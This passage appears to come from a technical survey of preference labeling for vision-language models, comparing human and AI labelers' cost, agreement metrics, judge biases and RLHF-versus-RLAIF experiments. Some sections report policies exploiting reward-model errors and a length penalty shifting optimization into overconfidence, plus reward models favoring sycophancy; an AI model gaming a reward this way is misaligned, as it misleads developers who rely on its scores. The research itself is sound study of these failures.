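Human labeling is slow even for a large team. The MM-RLHF annotators finished about 500 questions a day, so 100,000 would take them nearly seven months. The eight GPUs used for RLAIF-V would need 12 or 13 days for the same number of instructions, and doubling the GPUs would almost halve that time.

The difference matters most for methods that train in several rounds, because labeling for one round can't start until the previous round's policy has been trained. RLAIF-V took about 12 hours to collect the data for each round of 4,000 instructions, while a team the size of MM-RLHF's would need eight days.

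A shortage of qualified people can limit how much hiring more annotators helps. For the RefoMB descriptions, Yu and colleagues accepted only annotators whose English was equivalent to a TOEFL score of at least 110 out of 120. The supervisors of MM-RLHF were multimodal researchers. Labeling medical scans or advanced mathematics would require still rarer skills and probably pay above 10 dollars an hour. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of human annotation limits how far their approach can scale, and propose having their reward model share the work with annotators in future.

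The privacy problem with proprietary labelers applies to outside annotators too, since they have to see the images. A hospital that can't allow either could use an open-weight labeler or construct pairs from existing reports.

### Labels for a changing policy

Preference labels lose value when the policy changes, because they describe the mistakes of whichever models wrote the answers. Yu and colleagues investigated why the public RLHF-V data helped LLaVA 1.5 7B less than their own data did. LLaVA 1.5 7B had written none of the original answers in RLHF-V; Muffin had written 38.7%, the first LLaVA 28.8%, and three other models the rest.

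Across the eight question types in MMHal-Bench, LLaVA 1.5 7B's scores had a correlation of −0.09 with Muffin's and −0.08 with the first LLaVA's, so the models tended to struggle with different kinds of question. The correlation was 0.81 with OmniLMM, whose labels had transferred well to LLaVA 1.5. These correlations rest on only eight scores per model, but the training results are consistent with them. LLaVA 1.5 7B named an absent object in 28.5% of its descriptions after training on the RLHF-V data, compared with 10.1% after training on its own answers to the same prompts.

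A developer who relabels for every new model pays each time. Labeling the 16,000 instructions in RLAIF-V would cost about 770 dollars with the open labeler, 4,800 dollars with human rankings at LLaVA-RLHF's price, and about 21,000 dollars with detailed human scores at MM-RLHF's pace. So human labels make the most sense where a developer can reuse them, for instance to train a reward model or test other labelers.

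### Diminishing returns

Even free labels eventually stop being worth much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the benefit of preference training grows with the number of comparisons. They worked with text models and used a 70B reward model in place of human judges. Smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, learned from up to 300,000 of its choices. The improvement in answer quality followed

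$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far training may move the policy from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. If $K$ is too small, extra comparisons go to waste. If it is too large for the amount of data, the policy starts to exploit errors in the reward model.

When $K$ is not the limit, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons increases the gain by only 12%. The next tenfold increase, to a million, adds another 10%. At 30 cents per human comparison, those two steps would cost 27,000 and 270,000 dollars. The rule also fitted well when about a third of the labels differed from the 70B model's true ranking.

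That may help explain why noisy labels often work. By the earlier formula, 100,000 comparisons with 33% random errors are equivalent to about 11,600 clean ones. Under the square-root rule, this would reduce the gain by only about 10%. The estimate combines two results from different settings, so the exact figure means little, but it suggests that random errors are often tolerable.

Multimodal results are mixed. Silkie was still improving with the full VLFeedback dataset, perhaps because more of that data meant more kinds of image and task, whereas the comparisons in the text study came from only 1,000 prompts. Quadrupling the number of edited-caption pairs changed the 2B scorer's benchmark accuracy by at most 1.4 points. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) also reports diminishing returns for image generators trained with real photographs as the preferred examples, and finds that choosing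 good photographs matters more than having many.

One reason is that large automatic datasets contain many easy pairs. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 180,000 constructed pairs, holding out a tenth. They sorted the held-out pairs by how clearly CLIP and a multimodal model could tell the two answers apart. During ordinary DPO, the policy's rewards rose quickly on the easy pairs and stayed lower on the hard ones. Hallucinations fell, but so did general ability. Qiu and colleagues reduced the problem without new labels by keeping the policy closer to its starting point on easy pairs.

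## Label errors, and which labeler biases the trained model inherits

Collecting more labels compensates for random mistakes but not for a labeler's consistent biases, so a developer needs to know how often the labels are wrong and whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Published agreement figures are less useful than they seem because researchers measure agreement in different ways.

### What an agreement figure measures

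Li and colleagues reported that GPT-4V agreed with people on 76% of VLFeedback pairs, as often as people agreed with one another. In the RLAIF-V study, Yu and colleagues reported 92.3% agreement for the same dataset. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies treated ties. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4V's choices with people's own choices of the better answer, whereas Yu and colleagues counted a label as right whenever the chosen answer was at least as good as the rejected one.

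Suppose people check 100 labels and find the chosen answer better in 60 pairs, equally good in 25 and worse in 15. The agreement rate depends on how the 25 ties are treated.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 60 of 75 | 80% |
| Count them as correct | 85 of 100 | 85% |

Including or excluding ties can change which judge looks better. In results that Ko and colleagues collected on *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched human judgments more often than GPT-4V with ties included (55.6% versus 53.8%) but less often without them (66.8% versus 71.7%). The original study reported 77% for GPT-4V without ties, and the 71.7% comes from a later repeat. Ko and colleagues cite the drop as an example of a provider's updates changing a judge without notice.

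Yu and colleagues checked their RefoMB test differently, by showing an annotator GPT-4's verdicts and asking only whether each was right. The annotator accepted 96 of 100, compared with 85 of 100 for MMHal-Bench. People may accept a verdict they wouldn't have reached on their own, so this method probably gives higher figures than comparing independent choices.

The RLAIF-V figures also seem to come from very small samples. Its four agreement rates for open-weight labelers correspond exactly to 29, 27, 25 and 20 pairs out of 30. Multiples of 30 would fit too, but 30 is the smallest sample that gives all four. The 92.3% for VLFeedback doesn't fit 30, though it would fit 24 pairs out of 26 or 36 out of 39. If the sample was 30, the uncertainty is large:

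| Labels | Reported agreement | 95% interval for 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 34B labeler, counting rejected claims | 96.7% | 83–99% |
| 12B labeler, counting rejected claims | 90.0% | 74–97% |
| 34B labeler, percentage of rejected claims | 83.3% | 66–93% |
| 34B labeler, whole answers | 66.7% | 49–81% |

The sample is large enough to show that counting rejected claims gives better labels than grading whole answers, but too small to show that the 34B labeler is more accurate than the 12B one, or that either is more accurate than GPT-4V.

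Agreement is also different from accuracy. If two people each pick the better answer with probability $a$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$a^2+(1-a)^2$$

An agreement rate of 76% then means that each person, like GPT-4V, is right about 86% of the time. But if people and GPT-4V both tend to choose longer answers, they will agree more often without being more accurate. On prompts designed to elicit unsafe replies, people agreed with GPT-4V 71% of the time and with one another 69%. With 200 pairs per test, chance could easily produce a difference this small.

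### Why judge benchmarks disagree

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the test. Zhang and colleagues trained the MM-RLHF reward model on human labels, and it picked the better answer in about 85% of 170 pairs from their own dataset, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. On the broader VL-RewardBench, it scored only about 50%, while GPT-4o scored 62.4%. In the first test, the reward model had to predict the choices of the same annotators who had labeled its training data. That test used only ten questions per category, with several pairs per question, so one misread image could affect several results.

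Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a reward model ranked every pair for a question correctly. A model trained only on people's choices did so about half the time. Training on the annotators' written reasons added 5 points, and training on expanded versions of those reasons added 17. Supplying the human reasons during the test raised the figure to about 90%, so most of the remaining errors came from the critiques the model wrote, not from turning a good critique into a score.

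The table gathers recent results for judges of written answers. The ranges cover different studies, ways of averaging and, in two rows, languages.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61–66% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56–79% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62–71% | – |
| Linear scorer on Qwen3-VL-32B | 72% | About level with GPT-4o |
| VL-MDR 7B | 72% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained to judge | 81% | 66% |

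Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash vary especially widely. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.3%, while the higher figures come from *Lost in Translation*. Different prompts or reasoning settings may explain the gap. The trained Qwen3-VL-8B scores far above GPT-4o on one benchmark and below it on the other, so a single score isn't enough to choose a labeler.

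A small lead on a benchmark is also weak evidence that one scorer is better than another. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* estimates that Multimodal RewardBench would need 13 times as many pairs to establish whether the paper's 32B scorer or GPT-4o is better.

The same paper, from October 2026, shows that scorers with similar benchmark accuracy can learn different things. It split its edited captions by whether CLIP could detect the changed fact, then trained one scorer on each half. The two scorers had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations. Benchmark rank also did not predict which scorers would choose the best of 16 answers.

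The paper cites some evidence in the benchmarks' favor. In earlier work, judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench had a correlation above 0.9 with how well they selected answers to difficult exam questions. Those judges wrote out their verdicts, while the scorers only produce a number, so a benchmark may be useful for comparing very different general models but not for choosing between similar reward models.

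### Judging without looking

One question in the study by Zou and colleagues asks for the name of a park. The correct answer is that the image doesn't show the name, while the other answer gives an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge model prefers the invented name, although the same model, when asked directly, correctly answers that the name isn't visible.

Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias. An answer is informative in their sense if it adds explanations, facts or examples to a minimal reply. They had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image or considering accuracy. They then calculated

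$$\text{bias}=\text{accuracy when the more informative answer is right}-\text{accuracy when it is wrong}$$

They also tested the judges without the image. The table shows results on *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, with accuracy in percent and bias in percentage points.

| Judge | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image | Bias | Bias with equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 59.0 | 44.6 |
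| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 40.6 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 36.7 |

Including the image improved accuracy by less than 3 points, and LLaVA-1.6-34B did slightly better without it. Equalizing answer lengths reduced the bias, but most of it remained.

People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of these pairs. That share implies that GPT-4o was right about 85% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer, but only 26% of the time when they preferred the other one. A rule that always picked the more informative answer would score 68% without using the images, which is higher than any judge in the study scored. When Zou and colleagues balanced the two kinds of pair, the judges' accuracy fell to about 55%.

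However, the method treats the human labels as correct by definition. If annotators also favored informative answers that were wrong, the test would count a judge as correct for making the same mistake. The test is good evidence that these judges give too little weight to the image, but it can't show that people are less biased.

Training can create a similar shortcut. Zou and colleagues cite work by a different Li and colleagues (2025), which found that multimodal reward models generalize poorly when they learn patterns visible in the text alone. To fix this, Li's group changed the training data so that the model needed the image more often.

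### Length, order and formatting

The most controlled measurements of these biases come from text-only judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In 50 of the pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. Other pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with formatting such as headings and bullet points. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer minus the share in which it chose the other.

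| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Three of the five judges preferred padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred concise ones. When the shorter answer was cut off, all five chose the full answer at least 88% of the time, so some judges can distinguish added content from padding.

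Reward models can also be biased for or against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Bias After Another* by comparing a wrong answer to each school mathematics problem with two correct ones, which averaged 171 and 477 words. An older reward model was much more likely to choose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was long.

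On M-JudgeBench, a benchmark for multimodal judges, Qwen3-VL-8B chose a bare correct answer over a long wrong one only 2.7% of the time. But Chen and colleagues built those pairs from questions that none of their answer-writing models had solved. A judge that can't solve a question has little basis for choosing an unexplained answer, so the figure reflects both length bias and the difficulty of the questions.

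*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* shows that a small length difference between captions can introduce a length preference. In about a third of its edited pairs, the bad caption was roughly 5% shorter than the good one. The 2B and 8B scorers were trained on the same captions but developed opposite length preferences, so the training data alone didn't determine the direction of the bias.

Answer order matters less than it used to, at least in Soumik's test, where no judge favored the first or second of two identical answers by more than 0.04. But this test is lenient, because a judge can easily notice that the answers are the same and declare a tie. Soumik cites work by Bellibatlu (2026) in which eight of nine judges tended to always choose the first answer in pairwise tasks. Fein and colleagues also found that answer order affects reward models.

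### A labeler's own style, and confident answers

In VLFeedback, GPT-4V gave its own answers an average of 4.70 out of 5, while the next-highest-rated model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged 3.95. The gap could reflect better answers rather than favoritism, since GPT-4V was the strongest model in the pool and hallucinated less in other tests. Measuring favoritism requires human ratings of the same answers, or pairs of equally good answers from different sources.

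In the same data, GPT-4V rated LLaVA-1.5-13B at 3.06, well below the smaller version of the same model, and gave it the lowest ethics score of all 12 models. This result is harder to explain, though a formatting or generation problem might be responsible. Whatever the cause, DPO on these labels trains the policy to avoid the features that distinguished the 13B model's answers.

Soumik found that a judge's preferences among model families varied and didn't consistently favor its own family. Fein and colleagues found that reward models scored text higher or lower depending on how closely it resembled the writing of a particular language model, which wasn't necessarily from the reward model's family. Using a labeler from another company therefore doesn't guarantee labels free of stylistic bias.

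Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five of their reward models scored a wrong answer higher without this phrase than with it. Adding the phrase to correct answers cut the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. If multimodal reward models behave the same way, they will discourage answers that mention that a sign is blurred or that an object might be something else, even though such answers are often the most accurate ones available.

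### Human labelers have habits too

People, like models, may judge a long image description by how good it sounds instead of checking every claim against the picture. In VisionArena, answer length strongly predicted users' votes on image descriptions. This resembles the length bias of model judges, although some users may have had good reasons to want more detail.

On formatting, people appear less biased than model judges. Soumik had two annotators compare 30 of the pairs with identical content. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. With so few decisions, 57% is not clearly different from no preference, and two annotators are weak evidence of what people in general prefer.

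Sun and colleagues told crowdworkers to reward honest uncertainty, but an annotator may still take a firm tone as a sign that the writer saw the image clearly. Such judgments in the training data could partly explain why the reward models score hedged answers lower. The training itself could also contribute, and the experiments by Fein and colleagues don't separate the two causes.

This field has little direct evidence on annotator fatigue, but the workload makes it a concern. MM-RLHF's long questions each take more than eight minutes, so a full-time annotator could answer at most about 60 a day. A tired annotator may click at random, which adds noise that more labels can average out, or may start choosing whichever answer looks more thorough, which adds a bias. A project could tell the two apart by repeating some questions at different times of day and comparing the errors.

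The choice of labelers affects what gets noticed and valued. To measure agreement on VLFeedback, Li and colleagues used six volunteers who already knew the guidelines. These volunteers, like RefoMB's highly qualified annotators, are probably careful, but they may share assumptions about what makes an answer helpful. If they all find a formal description clearer, their high agreement will hide that preference. A blind user or someone unfamiliar with the local street signs might choose differently.

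### Blind spots that labeler and policy share

A labeler is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the policy. An early version of the RLAIF-V paper provides a rough test of this. Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B with three labelers, including LLaVA 1.5 7B itself. Before this training, the policy mentioned an object that was not in the image in about 54% of its descriptions and answered 73.5% of AMBER's yes/no questions correctly.

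| Labeler | Method | Descriptions naming an absent object | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | Whole answers | 48.4% | 54.5% |
| OmniLMM 12B | Whole answers | 46.7% | 57.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | Whole answers | 58.4% | 74.5% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | Claims | 39.5% | 77.4% |
| OmniLMM 12B | Claims | 33.0% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | Claims | 20.6% | 80.5% |

With claim checking, training on labels from the policy's own starting version reduced hallucination, but much less than training on the 34B model's labels did. One likely reason is that the starting version shares the policy's mistakes. The 34B model may also interpret images more accurately, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. A fairer test would compare two labelers of equal accuracy, one with the policy's weaknesses and one with different ones.

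A labeler can be useful even when its strengths and weaknesses resemble those of the model being trained. OmniLMM's scores across question types resembled those of LLaVA 1.5 7B, yet its labels reduced hallucinations more than the policy's own labels did.

### From a biased labeler to a biased policy

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* derives what a linear scorer learns from a set of pairs. Let $d=h^+-h^-$ be the difference between the model's internal vectors for the chosen and rejected answers. With a penalty on large weights, the best weights $w^*$ satisfy

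$$D\,w^*=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\,w^{*\top}d)\,d\big]$$

Here $\beta$ scales the score difference in the loss, while $\lambda$ and the matrix $D$ set the penalty. The $\sigma$ term is the probability that the scorer puts the pair in the wrong order. The scorer therefore learns the average difference between chosen and rejected answers, with more weight on the pairs it still gets wrong.

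A wrong label reverses the sign of $d$. Random errors shrink the average of $d$ across pairs but don't add a new direction to it. If the labeler consistently favors longer answers, however, the length component of $d$ points the same way in most pairs and remains in the average.

For example, suppose two labelers judge the same 1,000 pairs, and the better answer is longer in 500 of them. Each labeler makes 200 mistakes, one at random and the other only by choosing a longer, worse answer.

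| | Random mistakes | Length-biased mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels when the better answer is longer | 400 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Correct labels when the better answer is shorter | 400 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Longer answer chosen | 500 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 |

Both labelers are 80% accurate. Length doesn't predict the winner with the random labeler, but with the biased one, a Bradley-Terry model using only length would score the longer answer 0.85 points higher. More labels would make that estimate more precise without removing the bias.

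The policy may not adopt a bias that the reward model or the loss has learned, because it has to produce answers that differ in the relevant way, and the KL penalty holds it near its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small text model with one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had found to score hedged answers lower. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the text model's expressed confidence stayed at its original level.

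For multimodal policies, there is much less evidence than for judges, and most of it is indirect:

- LLaVA-RLHF became wordier, but its reward model was weak in other ways too, so the human labels may not have been the cause.
- Silkie's answers also grew slightly longer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V may favor verbose but inaccurate answers, yet Silkie's hallucination score improved.
- The two control models in the VLFeedback study lost perception accuracy, but the fixed rules behind their labels were much more extreme than the bias of any real labeler.
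- In the early RLAIF-V experiment, whole-answer grades from the two smaller labelers cut the policy's AMBER accuracy by 16 to 19 points. Claim checking by the same labelers raised it slightly.

The RLAIF-V result is the clearest sign that poor labels from real models can damage a multimodal policy, but it doesn't show which bias was responsible. To test this directly, one could train two copies of a policy on the same answers, using labels that are equally accurate but differ in one measured bias, and check whether that bias appears in the policies' new answers.

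A scorer can also pass on a bias when it chooses among finished answers, without any training of the policy. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, the scorer that had learned to recognize who wrote a caption picked the caption with more hallucinations in every best-of-N comparison.

### Removing the bias from the pairs

A developer can prevent some biases by controlling how the two answers in a preference pair differ. Sampling both from the same policy, as RLAIF-V does, removes most differences in style, but one answer can still be longer, and the policy and labeler can still make the same mistake.

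Balancing average lengths, as RLAIF-V does, may not be enough either. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* shows mathematically that lengths have to match among answers with the same content, not just across the dataset. For example, the chosen answers could be longer than the rejected ones for street scenes and shorter for charts. The averages would balance, but the policy could still learn a different length preference for each kind of image.

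Asking the judge twice, with the answers swapped the second time, removes a simple preference for the first answer. Soumik kept a verdict only if both runs agreed and otherwise recorded a tie, which doubles the cost and leaves fewer usable pairs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised agreement with people by 4.7 points, though the gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Combining the swap with a list of criteria and step-by-step reasoning raised agreement by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. This brought Gemini 2.5 Flash to 71.0% agreement, the best result in the study, at about a tenth of a cent per evaluation. Swapping the answers does not correct a bias toward length or formatting, because neither changes with position.

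Several labelers can correct one another if their mistakes differ. Three independent labelers who are each right 86% of the time produce a correct majority about 95% of the time. If labelers share a bias, their vote will preserve it. A majority vote among Soumik's five judges would have kept the preference for markdown, because four of them had it. Adding people helps only to the extent that their biases differ from the models'.

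BIRCH, a method from Zou and colleagues, tries to make the judge look at the image before comparing answers. The judge first rewrites the candidate answers to remove claims that the image doesn't support, while keeping valid details, and then compares the original answers with this corrected version. BIRCH reduced informativeness bias by up to 17% and raised accuracy by up to 9.8%. Because the same model does the correcting, the corrected version can still be wrong if the model misreads the image.

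### Audits, and fixes that create another bias

A random human audit can miss a large bias. In the data from Zou and colleagues, it would show that GPT-4o was right on about 66% of pairs, but not that its accuracy dropped to 26% when the more informative answer was wrong. Checking 100 pairs where the more informative answer was wrong and 100 where it was right would reveal the difference, with a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points on each rate. The auditors need to check accuracy against the image, because if they are asked which answer they prefer, they could also favor the more detailed one.

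Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's internal state. They averaged its activations over answers with a feature, such as hedging, and over matching answers without it. The difference between the averages gave a direction $p$ of length 1, which they removed from each activation $h$:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

This reduced biases about length, uncertainty and answer order without noticeably lowering general accuracy. It worked poorly for sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) and preferences about a model's writing style. These last two biases don't seem to lie along one simple direction.

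Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning experiment with a penalty for length:

$$r_{\text{new}}=r-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They tried $\lambda$ at 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs at each value. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the correction had worked.

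Lamparth and colleagues explain this as optimization moving from one flaw in the reward to another. A simpler effect may also contribute, because the penalty subtracts 0.8 points for a ten-token hedge when $\lambda$ is 8 and so rewards the model for leaving out expressions of doubt.

They also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere. Even knowing the true quality of those answers wouldn't help, because training leads the policy to write different ones. None of the 30 published bias-reduction methods they examined reported enough evidence to establish success. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two starting models, or to choose the best of several answers from each, and then measuring the accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting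 answers. The experiment used a text model with 3 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in multimodal models, where developers would also need to measure hallucinations.

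## Experiments that compare human, AI and mixed feedback

Researchers have to train a model on each source of labels and compare the results to find out which source trains the better model. A fair comparison changes only the labeler and keeps the same prompts, models that write the answers, number of pairs, training method and starting model. The table shows whether the main comparisons meet these conditions.

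| Study | Sources compared | Prompts | Answer writers | Number of pairs | Training method | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Human and AI labels, text only | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Li and colleagues | Human corrections, GPT-4V ratings | Different | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| Amirloo and colleagues | Human corrections, GPT-4V ratings, planted errors | Different | Different | Same | Same | Same |
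| Amirloo and colleagues | Human corrections, open judge | Same | Different | Probably the same | Similar | Same |
| Yu and colleagues | Human corrections, claim checks | Same | Different | Unclear | Same | Same |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4V ratings, claim checks | Different | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| Xiong and colleagues | Reward model trained on human choices, LLaVA-Critic | Same | Same at first | Same | Same | Same |

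Only the text study had people and a model label the same pairs. In most of the image studies, both the labeler and the answers being labeled changed, and the answers have a large effect on the results.

### The same pairs, labeled twice

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues started with existing datasets in which people had compared two summaries of a Reddit post or two replies in a conversation. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, label the same pairs, showing it each pair in both orders and averaging the results. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model with reinforcement learning. Human evaluators ranked the answers.

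| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred over the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred over the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred over RLHF | 50% | 52% |

RLHF and RLAIF were statistically tied on both tasks. On prompts that might elicit harmful replies, evaluators judged 64% of the starting model's replies harmless, compared with 76% after RLHF and 88% after RLAIF. The human labels came from earlier projects, and annotators with different instructions might have closed the gap, so this doesn't show that people are generally worse at recognizing harm.

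The two sets of labels still differed slightly. Each human label recorded only which option was preferred, while each AI label was a probability, such as 60% to 40%, so it could also show how close the choice was.

Sharma and colleagues object that AI feedback may only make up for earlier training data from a weaker model. If so, the small model might have learned as much by imitating PaLM 2 Large. The finding that RLAIF and RLHF performed equally well would still hold, because both policies started from the same model.

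Two other results from Lee and colleagues suggest that a stronger labeler isn't essential. With a labeler the same size as the policy, evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, only slightly less than with the large labeler. For helpful dialogue, they had the starting model score the policy's answers directly during reinforcement learning, and evaluators preferred the resulting model to the starting model 66% of the time.

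Sharma and colleagues didn't test human feedback and caution against extending their conclusion to it. People find it easier to compare responses than to write them, so comparisons may still be a good use of an annotator's time.

The tie on text also may not carry over to images. A model can read the whole Reddit post when it compares two summaries, but it may misread a photograph when it compares two descriptions of it.

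### Human corrections and AI labels for images

Li and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen-VL-Chat on the 1,400 human-corrected pairs in RLHF-V and another on 1,400 pairs from VLFeedback, each made up of the answers that GPT-4V had ranked highest and lowest for a prompt. Training on the GPT-4V labels improved scores on MM-Vet and the perception part of MME but left the MMHal-Bench score about the same. Training on the human corrections reduced hallucinations on MMHal-Bench but lowered scores on MM-Vet and the reasoning part of MME.

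Li and colleagues conclude that AI labels bring more comprehensive improvements, and they attribute RLHF-V's narrow scope to the slowness of human annotation. But the experiment compares two sets of instructions at least as much as it compares people with GPT-4V. RLHF-V's annotators were asked only to fix hallucinations, which is what improved, while GPT-4V was also asked to rate helpfulness.

Amirloo and colleagues ran a larger version with LLaVA 1.6-7B, using DPO on 5,000 random pairs from each of three datasets. The hallucination grade comes from their version of MMHal-Bench, in which the judge sees the image. The last column shows the share of objects in an image that the model's description mentions.

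| Training data | Hallucination grade (higher is better) | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 86.4 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1% |
| RLHF-V, corrected by people | 3.35 | 84.4 | 72.1 | 39.7 | 64.7% |
| VLFeedback, rated by GPT-4V | 3.00 | 86.3 | 83.1 | 43.2 | 68.0% |
| POVID, errors planted by GPT-4V | 2.93 | 88.2 | 81.9 | 43.4 | 71.8% |

The human corrections produced the best hallucination grade and the worst score in every other column. Caution probably explains part of this, since the model also mentioned fewer objects. But caution in descriptions wouldn't obviously lower the POPE score, which only tests whether the model can tell if particular objects are present.

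The range of prompts doesn't seem to explain the losses. In a separate test, Amirloo and colleagues used GPT-4 to insert errors into good answers from VLFeedback. They compared 5,000 pairs with prompts from all nine of its source datasets with another 5,000 whose prompts came only from LLaVA's own instruction-training data. LLaVA-Bench scores were almost the same with both (86.7 and 86.6). The narrower set did better on POPE and MM-Vet, but its hallucination grade was lower, at 2.96 against 3.33 for the broader set. RLHF-V's prompts could still be narrow in some more harmful way, but a lack of variety is not enough to explain an LLaVA-Bench score of 72.1.

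The same study tested whether it mattered which model wrote the chosen answers. Training on answers by GPT-4V gave scores of 86.8 on LLaVA-Bench and 40.1 on MM-Vet. Training on answers by LLaVA 1.5-7B, which is weaker than the model being trained, gave 88.6 and 42.2, and the hallucination grades differed by no more than 0.01. GPT-4V had ranked all of these answers best for their prompts, so they were good examples of each model's work. Answers from the stronger model brought no advantage, and answers from an older model of the same family may have been easier to learn from.

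### When the policy writes the answers

Yu and colleagues report the most striking result in favor of AI labels. They trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on the RLHF-V prompts with three kinds of pair. The table also includes the untrained model for comparison.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Descriptions naming an absent object | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 54.5% | 73.5% |
| Human-corrected | Other models' original answer | 28.5% | 76.4% |
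| Human-corrected | The policy's own | 25.7% | 73.3% |
| The policy's own | The policy's own | 10.1% | 80.1% |

The human annotators had never corrected LLaVA 1.5 7B's own mistakes, so the difference between 28.5% and 10.1% alone does not show that a 34B labeler is far better than people.

The row that pairs human-corrected answers with the policy's own rejected ones helps separate the effects. Using the policy's own mistakes as the rejected answers lowered the rate by only 2.8 points. Replacing the human-corrected answers with the policy's own better attempts lowered it by another 15.6 points. Yu and colleagues say the human-corrected answers were of higher quality and made the labels more precise, yet training on them produced a worse model than training on the policy's own attempts. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using on-policy data, at least for this model, but very weak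 evidence on whether people or models are better judges. Testing that would require people to compare two of LLaVA 1.5 7B's own answers, as the labeler did.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), which introduced OPA-DPO, gives a theoretical reason why unfamiliar answers are hard to learn from. The best policy for a given reward multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. In practice, probabilities are tiny rather than zero, and the problem shows up in how strongly DPO pushes on each pair. The push is proportional to

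$$\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid I,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid I,x)}\right)$$

which is 0.5 at the start of training. Suppose a corrected answer has 60 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.2. The probability of the whole answer is about $10^{-42}$. If training makes it $10^{20}$ times more likely and leaves the rejected answer alone, the push falls to 0.01 with $\beta$ at 0.1. DPO then treats the pair as nearly solved, although the policy would still essentially never write the corrected answer.

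The paper's claim that such answers are impossible to learn is too strong for real training. The human-corrected pairs came entirely from other models' answers, yet training on them roughly halved LLaVA 1.5 7B's hallucination rate. A policy can learn from a correction without ever reproducing it, because training on one answer also changes the probabilities of similar ones.

*P²-DPO* (2026) makes the same argument but defines on-policy more loosely, as any answer to which the starting model gives a non-trivial probability, even if the policy didn't write it. POVID's chosen answers would probably qualify because they come from LLaVA's instruction data, which may be one reason why POVID did less damage than RLHF-V in the comparison of 5,000 pairs. Under this definition, human corrections might work better if people corrected the policy's own answers and the developer fine-tuned the policy on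 the corrected versions before starting DPO. OPA-DPO already does this with GPT-4V in place of the annotators.

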